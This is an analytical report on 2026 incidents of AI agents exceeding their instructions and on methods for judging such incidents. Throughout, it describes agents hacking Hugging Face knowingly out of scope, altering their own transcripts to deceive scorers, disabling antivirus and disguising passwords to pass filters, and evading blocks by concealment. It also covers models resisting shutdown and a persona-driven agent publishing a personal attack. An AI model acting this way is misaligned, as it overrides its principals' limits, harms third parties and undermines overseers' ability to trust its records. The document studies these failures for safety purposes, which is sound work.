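The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the message board. It contained about 1.2 million entries that began with the same two letters, which the agents had adopted to mark their messages. Most entries were fragments of files, because an agent had to cut a file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. Once reassembled, the entries came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. The total is over 70,000 with an allowance for entries that the investigators could not classify.

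The other source was about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long, tokens being the word fragments that models read and write.

The investigators needed both the board messages and the transcripts. The messages were terse and full of abbreviations, so a reader who saw only the board could easily misunderstand them. For a while the investigators thought "PHASEONE" meant the first phase of a joint project, and they learned only on their last visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. Each transcript covers one agent and shows little of what the others were doing. Reading both can settle questions that either one leaves open. On 9 July, for example, one agent told the board that it was about to try something that might crash its own system, and then posted nothing more. Other agents concluded that it had destroyed its own run and warned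 against repeating the experiment. The first agent's transcript ends right after the attempt, which supports their conclusion.

To join the sources, the investigators traced messages back to the agents that had written and read them, which also let them measure how much they were missing. On their first visit, at the end of July, OpenAI had given them about 80 transcripts and then some 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their second visit, in early August, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages on the attack and traced a quarter of them. The transcripts the investigators had been studying therefore held only a minority of the relevant activity.

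A set of transcripts chosen for signs of intrusion tends to leave out agents that looked at the board and held back. For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts using a much simpler rule, which was to include any ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July whose text contained the board's address. The investigators again sampled 100 messages. This time they traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, identified the likely author of six more, and could not explain one.

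They conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample supports that: if the true share were only 95%, there would be about a 4% chance of missing at most one message in a sample of 100. They estimate that the transcripts record less of the activity, a little over 90%, because many have gaps or end early. Both the messages and the transcripts came from one message board, so the check would miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using that board. Scans of the transcripts found agents exchanging files and notes elsewhere, apparently on a small scale.

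### Putting the events in order

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not recover those in the time available. The investigators estimated them from points where the current time appeared in a transcript, such as when an agent asked its computer for the date or received a web page stamped with the time. They assumed that the steps between two such points were evenly spaced in time.

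They tested this by hiding known times and estimating each one from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 trials, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates fell within five minutes. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, so a hidden one usually had close neighbours. Where known times were scarce, the estimates could be far off, by about nine hours in the worst case. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, half of them between known points, and for these the estimates were right to within a few minutes.

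The two published reports allow another check, since OpenAI lists the main events with times of its own.

| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the main message board | 8 July, about 23:00 | 8 July, 16:01 |
| Agent posts Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, about 09:40; two credentials | 10 July, 09:41; 14 credentials |
| Hugging Face server first returns private data | 11 July, about 04:40 | 11 July, 04:38 |
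| Agent first runs commands on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, about 16:00 | 11 July, 16:07 |

The times for the attack itself agree to within minutes. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Wijk and colleagues took some technical details from timelines that OpenAI and Hugging Face had already published.

The reports date the message board seven hours apart, probably because they define its start differently. By the investigators' account, PHASEONE10841 discovered that it could write to the server about seven hours before it posted its request for help. OpenAI seems to have dated the board from the first thing an agent wrote there, and the investigators from the first message meant for others. The number of credentials is harder to reconcile. Both reports describe the same agent finding credentials at the same minute, but one counts two and the other 14, and neither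 explains why. The difference hardly changes the overall account, but it leaves unclear whether the agent found credentials for another 12 users.

Small timing errors affect conclusions about which agent acted first. At least three agents seem to have altered their records before the one whose method spread across the board, but the investigators acknowledge that their reconstructed times may be wrong. The order has to be right to establish whether a behaviour spread from one agent or arose separately in several.

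### Using a model to read the transcripts

No person could have read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days on site, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 worth of model time.

The investigators ran twelve searches over the whole set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, helping other agents, deceiving people or trying to alert someone. For each stretch of transcript, the model listed the entries that seemed relevant, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another copy of the model then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, went back to the transcripts for context, and wrote its conclusions. The investigators checked selected passages by hand.

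The figure of about 700 attackers comes from one of these searches. The report gives no error rate for it, so it is best read as an estimate. When the investigators saw that the model could not distinguish two categories, they merged them. In some cases they ran out of time, and they say they did not manage to read much of what the model wrote about joint projects and team structures, or about efforts to get past automated security.

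### What the agents wrote about the limits of their task

Hugging Face could see what reached its servers, where an intruder that explores carefully and damages little looks much the same whether or not it knows it is trespassing. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote Hugging Face's investigation, said the agent had not been trying to break things and had moved rather cautiously, which was a fair description from the victim's side. Drawing on that investigation, Fortune (2026) said in a heading that the agents had not understood what they were doing. A reader could easily have concluded the same in late July, before anybody outside OpenAI had published findings from the transcripts.

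In the transcripts, however, Wijk and colleagues found agents writing that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server, or questioning whether the intrusion was ethical. They found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the intended task. One agent wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." It decided to continue. It had written down the limit before acting, so it knowingly went out of scope. The agents could tell the target from Hugging Face, although how much OpenAI's request to hack something explains their behaviour is a separate question.

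The number of the 700 that recognised this is less certain. The search for such statements covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, sampled early on from those OpenAI had picked for signs of intrusion. Recognition was common among the attackers in that sample, but the search gives no reliable percentage for the rest.

Some agents held back. One saw that another was uploading malicious data to Hugging Face, called it malicious activity and stayed out. A second had a credential that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to use it that way because of the ethical risk, but kept exploring with other stolen credentials. OpenAI quotes other agents that read the board, described the conduct there as clearly unethical and declined to join.

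In the most striking refusal, one agent vetoed another's plan to email a dataset's owner and ask for access. The agent with the plan had found a way to send messages from a hacked system, but it worried that the email might amount to manipulating a real person, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. It obeyed the veto. The name of the agent that objected matches, apart from one capital letter, the name of the agent that had found the stolen credentials and first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. If they were the same agent, it had real limits but drew them where a person hardly would, since it played a central part in the break-in and yet treated a polite email as going too far.

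Agents could also quickly set aside their own objections. OpenAI describes an agent that planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after writing that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the second had no more right to permit it than the first did.

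Hardly any agents considered alerting a person. A search of the whole set returned ten candidates, and after removing false alarms the investigators counted between three and six. None of these agents alerted anyone. According to the model that analysed these cases, some wrote that reporting was not their task, some saw no way to reach anyone and did not look for one, and others raised the problem on the message board. The second reason is partly convincing, because an agent in a sealed test has no obvious person to write to, but it does not explain why hundreds of others never raised the possibility.

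### Records that the agents had altered

All of this depends on the transcripts being accurate, but at least 96 of them, about 7%, contain passages where an agent altered the record of what it did. The investigators found only small tests of this technique, which were obvious once someone looked. They saw no case in which an agent used it to hide anything important, and no successful attempt to rewrite earlier parts of a transcript.

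The agents' stated purpose was always to deceive the scorer they imagined, not the people who might read the record later. That is somewhat reassuring about their aims, but an altered record still misleads investigators.

The 7% is probably too low. The search that produced it missed several alterations that the investigators knew about from elsewhere, including one by PHASEONE10841, and an earlier search for deception had missed the alterations entirely. More skilful alterations would also be harder to find. The investigators argue that if any agent had made such alterations, they would expect to see attempts of middling skill as well, and they saw none. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the agents improved gradually and that the intermediate attempts would have been visible. It helped most that the agents showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, because an agent that writes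 openly that it is altering the record of an action gives investigators a good clue.

OpenAI, however, says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues say the alterations appear in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the one it handed over, but neither group says so in its report. Until OpenAI clears this up, an assessor should check any important action against a record the agent could not reach, such as the logs of the server at the other end.

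The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained wide control over the machines that stored the board. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete messages before 13 July. They think later changes are unlikely because the agents had little reason to make any, but they had no transcripts from 19 July to check this.

### An analyst that had taken part

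The investigators relied on a model for most of the reading, and about 5% of the attacking agents had run on that same model. They had little choice, because OpenAI had made the research model unavailable and there was too much text to analyze by hand. They acknowledge that the analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, much of it hard to follow, and that they often had to accept the model's conclusions without checking them.

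Some of its errors were ordinary. It left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, which the investigators noticed only after some time, and it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect that other errors remain.

More seriously, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy of the model review the case, it said the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had obtained approval from the message board. The attacking agents had made the same mistake when they treated one another's permission as authorisation.

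The investigators found no sign that the model lied to them, but say they might not have noticed if it had. Using a model from another developer would have avoided asking a participant to describe its own side's conduct, but that model would probably have made ordinary mistakes too.

The bias they did observe was toward charitable readings of the agents, and it affects some findings more than others. A model with this bias is more likely to overlook deception than to invent it, so the conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive people is one of the weaker ones in the report. OpenAI's researchers told the investigators that their own monitors had found no notable deception so far, but those scans were unfinished. The finding that very few agents thought of alerting someone is more credible, because a model biased in the agents' favor would be likely to pick out such cases. The best-supported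 finding about the agents' reasoning is that at least some of them knew Hugging Face was off limits. It goes against the model's bias, and a person can read the evidence in the agents' own words.

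## Separating what the agent was told to do from what it did unasked

OpenAI had asked the agents that broke into Hugging Face to hack something, but not Hugging Face. In many disputed incidents, the agent similarly does what it was asked and then something more, and people who retell the incident describe all of it as either obedience or rebellion. It works better to split the incident into separate acts and ask whether anybody requested each one.

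An assessor can use four checks to separate what an agent was told to do from what it did unasked. First, the assessor collects every instruction the agent received, including the user's request, the system prompt, any persona file, notes saved from earlier sessions and messages from other agents. Second, the assessor marks each act as requested, invited, forbidden or not mentioned. Third, the assessor looks for signs that a person stepped in during the run, since a private message sent halfway through may be missing from the collected instructions. Fourth, the assessor changes the wording of the instructions and runs the agent again to see whether it does the same thing. Good records are enough for the first three checks, but the fourth requires the model and something close to the original setup.

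### A requested escape and an unrequested post

The first two checks resolve much of a case that Anthropic disclosed on 7 April 2026 in the system card (a long safety report) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. An earlier version of the model was running in a sandbox meant to allow access to only a few online services. A simulated user told it to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The model escaped, gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher, who was not expecting the message. It also posted details of its escape on several public but hard-to-find websites. Anthropic calls this posting a "concerning and unasked-for effort to demonstrate its success".

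The user had therefore requested the escape and the email, but not the posting. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* (2026) follows the same division, covering only the posting and expressly excluding the escape and the email. One press report collected there nevertheless describes the model as reaching the internet without authorisation, although internet access was a step towards sending the message the user had asked for.

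The internet access is the hardest part to classify. Anthropic lists it among the model's "additional, more concerning actions", but a model told to escape and contact someone outside needs some form of outside access. The model may still have gained more access than it needed to send the message. Judging that would require the exact wording of the instruction, which the system card only paraphrases.

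Other incidents in the same system card fall into different categories. When a researcher asked an earlier version of the model to end one evaluation, it shut down all similar evaluations, including other users'. This act was forbidden, as the model had been specifically warned to be careful about this. In another case, the model was preparing code-related material for an employee and published it on GitHub against that person's intent. Anthropic mentions no instruction to keep the material private, so this looks like a breach of an unstated expectation, like the gym member's reservation.

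### What a persona file invited

Persona files are harder to assess because they describe a character and leave the agent to work out what that character would do. The best-documented example began in February 2026, when an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a free Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice, as Willison (2026) described at the time. The post ran to about 1,100 words and attacked Shambaugh personally.

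Early coverage called the agent autonomous. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody could know this "unless we see the prompt". Much of the prompt did become public. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". Shambaugh published the operator's statement and the agent's persona file in a post that AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces in full.

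The operator had asked for some of what the agent did. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, respond to comments and write frequently about its work on a public blog. When it reported a comment to the operator, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". These instructions allowed the agent to blog about the rejection without approval.

The persona file encouraged a combative tone. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions and champion free speech. Under the heading "Don't stand down", it included the line "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." An agent with these instructions could be expected to argue back in public after its code was refused.

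The file also set a limit: "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." Read sensibly, the first sentence forbids a personal attack, but the last makes the limit very loose. Nothing in the file mentions researching a named person or publishing an attack on his character. The file therefore prompted the public quarrel but not the personal attack, though anyone who had read it had reason to expect trouble. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get models past their safety training.

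This assumes a person wrote the file, which is uncertain. OpenClaw's default persona file includes text inviting the agent to edit it, and the operator claims not to know when the lines about standing down and free speech appeared. Some lines have spelling mistakes that look human, while others read like a model's writing. If the agent added "Don't stand down", no person gave it the instruction that best explains the attack. A dated history of the file would settle who wrote the lines, and Shambaugh publicly asked for one before the operator came forward.

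The operator's denial, which is the main testimony that nobody directed the attack, is also not entirely clear. The operator writes, "I did not instruct it to attack your GH profile", but the next line as published is "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests that a "not" is missing from the second line.

### Looking for a human hand

Shambaugh looked for other evidence of a person at work. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – Forensics and More Fallout*, he plotted the agent's GitHub activity and found that it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in. He also thought the posts, with their research and factual errors, had appeared too quickly for a person to have written them by hand. The operator's later statement looks different from the agent's writing. It has spelling mistakes, and its curly apostrophes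 suggest somebody drafted it in a word processor.

All this makes it very likely that a model wrote the attack. It is much weaker evidence about whether somebody told the model to write it, because a single short message from the operator would have left the same pattern of activity. Shambaugh acknowledges this, and puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, the chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20%, and the chance that a person posed as an AI at 5%. The 5% rests on fairly solid evidence, but the split between 75% and 20% depends heavily on the word of an anonymous operator who kept the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh also notes that no logs of the agent's activity outside GitHub are available.

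Shambaugh does not rule out a human impostor, citing a study that he says estimated that 54% of activity on Moltbook came from people posing as bots. Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Within days, its agents appeared to be claiming consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and declaring hostility to humanity. Security researchers then found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and journalists found that people could post as any agent.

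*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to separate automatic posts from human-driven ones by their timing. Most agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, which wakes an agent on a schedule, here every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals, and that a person prompting it at odd moments would make them uneven. Li measured this unevenness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their mean.

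Suppose an agent's posts come 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours apart. The mean interval is 4 hours. The squared differences from the mean average 0.4, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.63 hours. Dividing it by the mean gives a coefficient of variation of about 0.16. Another agent posts at intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 2 and 16 hours. Its mean is also 4 hours, but its standard deviation is about 6 hours, so its coefficient is about 1.5. Li counts agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced, which puts the first agent in the autonomous group and the second in the human-influenced group.

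Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. The other 82% of all agents had posted too rarely to classify. The figure Shambaugh cites is therefore a share of the more active accounts, not of activity, and it measures irregular timing.

Posting times can also become irregular without human involvement. Moltbook went offline after a security breach, for about 44 hours by Li's count. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, apart from one 44-hour gap, would have a coefficient of about 1.45 over 20 intervals. Unless the analysis removes that gap, it would classify this fully automatic agent as human-influenced.

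Li had no posts whose true origin was known, so he relied on the shutdown to validate the method. Every agent's login had been reset, and he argues that human-driven and automatic agents should have come back at different times. But the paper gives two opposite accounts of which came back first. In one passage, human-influenced agents returned first and made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours. In another, automatic agents resumed before the human operators did, which Li uses to explain why 47.9% of agents were autonomous in the days after the restart. Both percentages could be correct because they cover different periods, but the two accounts of the order of return cannot both be true. The length of the shutdown is also in doubt, since the paper's start and end times are about 68 hours apart.

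The paper's most quoted finding is that none of six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous agent. But Li could classify the first author's timing for only four of the six. If only 15.3% of agents are autonomous, four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time. People may have staged the drama on Moltbook, which is plausible because anyone could easily post as an agent, but the timing evidence adds little support for this.

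Even a perfect version of this test would only show whether a person chose when the agent posted. An agent that posts every four hours without help may still be following instructions in a persona file to found a religion. In one of the six themes, for example, many agents wrote fondly about "my human". Li traced the phrase to an instruction file in which Moltbook suggested that they "share something you helped your human with today".

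### Changing the wording and running the agent again

Reading a prompt can suggest that a sentence invited an act, but testing whether the sentence made a difference takes an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one element of the prompt. In the best-known example, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems.

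The philosopher David Thorstad reviews the results and gives these rates in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), an article on whether people could switch off a dangerous AI.

| Instruction about shutdown | Rate of resistance |
|---|---|
| None | 88–95% for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 |
| Comply with shutdown | GPT-5 0%, o3 2%, Grok 4 72% |
| Comply even if it interferes with the current task | Grok 4 67% |
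| Compliance takes priority over "literally any other instruction" | Grok 4 2% |

The first row is less alarming than it looks because, as Thorstad points out, the researchers had told the models to finish a task and had given them no reason to think that a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. The second row is more informative because it shows that one sentence almost eliminated the behaviour in two models but left it at 72% in the third.

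Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined the same setup in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) by reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. The team found that the model was making a misguided attempt to complete what it treated as its main goal. Its reasoning often treated the shutdown notice as part of the puzzle, and sometimes raised the possibility that getting round the notice was the real test. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking the key will end the game may assume that the announcement is part of the game.

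The team then clarified the instructions. When the prompt stated that complying with shutdown came first, resistance disappeared in Gemini 2.5 Pro and in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Thorstad adds that the clarified instructions told the models how to comply, which was to keep asking for the next problem. Resistance also disappeared when the researchers explained that they were shutting the model down to wipe it and replace it with a more capable one. This is strong evidence against a powerful survival drive in these models, because a model with such a drive would have had more reason to resist after hearing that.

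The team concluded that unclear instructions explain the behaviour in this setup well and that the setup is a poor test of self-preservation, but it did not claim to have ruled self-preservation out. Its explanation fits Grok 4 least well. The team tested three other models, and in Palisade's experiments Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs after a clarification that most people would have found clear.

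Palisade's reply narrowed the disagreement. One of its researchers wrote that he and Neel Nanda of DeepMind had discussed the matter and both thought the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete the task rather than a general wish to survive. He added that an existence proof of this kind is useful but doesn't explain a model's motives, and that nobody should be satisfied with the current understanding of them.

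The two sides therefore broadly agree about the cause but disagree about how much to worry about it. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that the models worked out that being shut down would stop them from finishing, and that a direct order merely outweighed this reasoning. He therefore considers ambiguity the wrong description. Since being shut down gets in the way of almost any goal, he expects the same reasoning to recur in many other settings, and he doubts that developers can write a prohibition for each one. A DeepMind researcher replied that a goal users can set and limit in plain language is much less dangerous than one the model carries from task to task. His colleague accepted that clearer instructions are a "sticking plaster" and not a general cure.

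The dispute is about what an ablation can show. Adding a prohibition tests whether the model obeys it. If the behaviour stops, the assessor has learned how to prevent it, but not why it happened or that anyone had asked for it. Removing the instruction that might have encouraged the behaviour is a better test of its cause. The DeepMind team did something close to this when it asked models to shut down only after finishing their problems, which removed the conflict between the task and the shutdown. The models complied perfectly.

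Nobody has published a test of this kind for the Matplotlib agent. Such a test would give an agent the same rejection with and without persona file lines such as "Don't stand down" and compare how often it attacked the maintainer. This would show how much the persona file mattered, though the comparison would be imperfect because the operator had switched between models from several companies. Resampling, which means restarting the run from the moment of the decision, would also require the agent's transcript.

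### Office tasks that turned into attacks

Operators rarely tell an agent to attack anything, but they often tell it to be persistent. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (March 2026) examined what such instructions can lead to. Irregular built a simulated network for a fictional company and ran agents in it using publicly available models from leading developers. Irregular reports that the agents' instructions did not mention security or call for any attack.

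In the first scenario, a lead agent and an analyst agent did research for employees. An employee asked for the name of the next chief executive, which was in a restricted document on the company's internal wiki. The analyst found that it had no access and apologised. The lead agent's system prompt included "Do not take no for an answer!" and an instruction to have its subordinates "creatively work around any obstacles". The lead agent pressed the analyst increasingly hard, and in one run wrote, "Use EVERY trick, EVERY exploit, EVERY vulnerability! This is a DIRECT ORDER!" The analyst found a weakness in the wiki software and used it to read the document.

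Because the first check includes messages from other agents, the analyst's attack on the wiki, which followed a direct order, counts as prompted. The lead agent took the unrequested step when it turned an instruction to work around obstacles into an order to exploit vulnerabilities. An assessor who read only the system prompts would conclude that nobody had ordered an attack, and one who read only the analyst's transcript might blame whoever wrote the order.

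The other two scenarios started with a malicious user. In one, an intruder asked an agent that ran a backup server to download a file that was actually malware, and the server's antivirus software blocked it. The agent's system prompt included the words "Don't accept errors for any reason", and in one run the agent used an administrator's password it had come across to turn off the antivirus software. In the other, the user asked two agents to write a social media post containing login details and falsely claimed that management had approved it. A filter blocked the post, and in some runs the agents disguised the password until it got through. As with Mythos Preview, somebody had asked for part of the result, in these cases the file or the password, but the agents came up with the idea of defeating the safeguard.

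Irregular names four contributing factors. The first is open-ended tools, such as the ability to run any command. The second is what it calls a sense of agency, which comes from telling an agent that a task is urgent or that it should find a way past errors. The third is cues in the agent's surroundings, including "access denied" messages and mentions of security flaws. The fourth is a feedback loop in which two agents, neither able to finish, push each other to keep trying. Irregular says that not every case needed all four.

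The attacks can fairly be called uninstructed, but the prompts were not neutral. Taken literally, "Don't accept errors for any reason" covers an antivirus warning. According to Irregular, agent designers commonly write such sentences because they improve performance. If so, the more useful finding is that ordinary encouragement is sometimes enough to produce an attack, and the person writing it may not realise this.

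The study can't show how often that happens, because Irregular doesn't report the number of runs. It also doesn't name the models. It describes the antivirus result as one case among runs in which the agent was very likely to refuse, and says the agents usually refused to publish the password. It reports no runs without the encouraging sentences, and the four factors are its interpretation of what the cases had in common, not the result of an ablation. Irregular works with AI developers to test how well their models can hack, and it ends the study by advising companies to treat their own agents as possible attackers. It benefits if companies take that threat seriously, which is a reason to want the missing numbers, though not to doubt the transcripts it published.

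### "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks"

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who studies AI, has objected to describing the summer's incidents as AI "going rogue". "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. Developers had built the agents to find security flaws and had put the agents in faulty or deliberately permissive environments. She thinks the phrase "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incidents possible.

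She is right about much of what happened. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face were taking a hacking test. The UK's AI Security Institute had switched off the developers' safety filters and deliberately allowed internet access. An assessor who lists the hacking itself as unprompted has not first checked what the agents were told to do.

But a request to hack one system is not permission to hack others. In the AISI tests, agents took 19 actions outside the intended scope, in 10 of 122 runs. Since the other 112 runs stayed within scope, being asked to hack can't be the whole explanation. AISI's misconfigured prompts may account for part of the difference, though they don't easily explain the runs in which agents went out of scope without needing to. The model mattered too, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

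There is also evidence that agents recognised a limit and passed it anyway. Some of the agents at Hugging Face wrote that the attack was out of scope before joining it. Anthropic describes a case from ordinary coding work, where nobody had asked for hacking. A safeguard stopped an earlier version of Mythos Preview from starting a process with extra permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then disguised what it was doing and tried again, until a second safeguard stopped it.

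Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during episodes like this and regularly found patterns associated with rule violation and concealment, even where the written reasoning gave no clear sign of them. This is evidence that the model recognised what it was doing, but it is less direct than the model's written acknowledgement, because a pattern associated with rule-breaking might also be active when a model is only thinking about the rule.

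Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, puts more emphasis than Mitchell on what the agents chose to do. He told Scientific American that agents repeatedly chose unauthorised routes when these looked useful, and that the problem seems hard to fix because it appears at several developers who all have strong financial reasons to prevent it. Agents could behave this way without having aims of their own. Anthropic is fairly confident that the Mythos Preview incidents were attempts to complete users' tasks by unwanted means, with no hidden goal behind them. Mitchell's argument explains where the goal came from and who is responsible for the conditions, but not why agents noted a limit on how they could pursue the goal and then ignored it.

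## Testing explanations by rerunning the episode

A transcript can show that an agent noted a limit and then ignored it, but not always why. An assessor who still has access to the model can rerun it from the moment of decision with one fact changed and see whether it acts differently. Anthropic published a detailed study of this kind on 9 September 2026, covering four incidents in its own hacking tests. The study changed the explanation the company had given six weeks earlier for three of them.

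### Four tests that reached real systems

In each test, the model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and find its flag. The prompt said there was no internet access, which was false because of the configuration error, and did not specify which systems were in scope. In each run, one agent worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did outside it |
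|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for quitting did not work | Entered an outside party's machine, collected credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | It could not find the flag, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user data, read chat histories and deleted a user account |
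| Internal research model, June 2026 | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Entered an unrelated third party's system, downloaded files and left a remote-control program there |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It looked for a way to its target through the public internet | Published a malicious package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database |

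Mythos 5 put its package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. PyPI removed it in less than an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them, so the harm was less than 15 installations would usually cause. That was luck, since the model had not chosen who would install the package. It was preparing another one when its session timed out.

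Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that two of the three organisations in the first disclosure had not detected the activity before Anthropic contacted them.

### The July explanation and the September one

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. It said Claude appeared to have mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. The main evidence was Claude's chain of thought, in which it regularly called the internet a simulation.

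In a letter to Congress on 24 August, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 had recognized what publishing the package would mean on the real internet, then "convinced itself" that it was in a simulation. Greg Casar (2026), the congressman who had requested the information, replied that the company mentioned follow-up experiments but disclosed very little about their results. He added that nobody outside the company could check its assurances without the logs.

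The September study supplied many of those results, and Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript with it. The company now attributed the incidents to two faults in the models: biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is already doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also said that it should not have made such strong claims in July "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and blamed its wish to disclose quickly.

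The configuration error remains part of the explanation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mostly blames this error. It argues that because one outside partner built all four tests, the problem lies in the supply of test environments, not in four separate model failures. The article also cites a similar case at Meta, where a model hacked a real company during a safety test. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, identifies the Meta model as Muse Spark and also blames weak test environments and access controls. These accounts explain how a model had access to a real company, but not why Muse Spark used it.

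According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models for a May 2026 report that documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions. The number of incidents suggests that the problem extends beyond one company or test supplier, but it does not show what caused any particular incident.

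Anthropic agrees that its four incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments. But isolation and good conduct are separate safeguards. AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model still attacked people who had nothing to do with the test.

### How resampling works

An investigator resamples a run by choosing a decision point, keeping everything before it fixed, including the model's own earlier reasoning, and having the model continue from there many times. In the Mythos 5 transcript, which has 1,881 numbered actions, Anthropic used action 67, where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. The continuations differ because a language model's output is partly random. The share of them that contains the harmful action is the baseline rate.

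The investigator then changes one thing in the saved text, such as adding proof that the target is real, and runs the model again the same way. If the rate of harmful action shifts by more than chance would explain, the change mattered at that point in the episode. Anthropic used a Claude model to simulate the outside systems when a continuation lasted several steps, and another model to judge whether the harmful action had occurred.

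Comparing reruns can test the claim that a model attacked because it thought it was in a simulation. In a hypothetical example, suppose the model calls the target simulated in 90 of 100 unchanged reruns and attacks in 80. The investigator then adds clear proof that the target is real, and the model calls it simulated in only 10 of the next 100 reruns. If the model attacks only when it thinks the target is simulated, all 80 attacks in the first batch came from those 90 runs, a rate of 89%. At that rate, the second batch should contain about 9 attacks.

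Twelve attacks would support the claim, but 76 would undercut it, because at least 66 of those would have come from runs in which the model no longer called the target simulated. Checking how the model describes the target is essential because, if it still called the target simulated in 90 runs despite the added proof, an unchanged attack rate would show only that the proof had failed.

### What changed the models' behaviour

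Anthropic ran experiments of this kind on three of the four incidents. It did not resample the January case, which involved an early version of an older model.

| What Anthropic measured | Change to the transcript | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 acts outside its sandbox, action 67 | None | About 45% |
| | Signs that the internet is real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 publishes the package by its original route | One line stating that the host is on the public internet and is not a replica | 0% |
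| Opus 4.7 interacts with the real company's site | None | 69% |
| | Record showing an established business | 67% |
| | Notice on the site that access is not permitted | 23% |
| | Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |
| Research model backs off within 10 actions | None | 5.5% |
| | Company made to look fictional | 0% |
| | Sentence in its own reasoning that the company is real | 100% |

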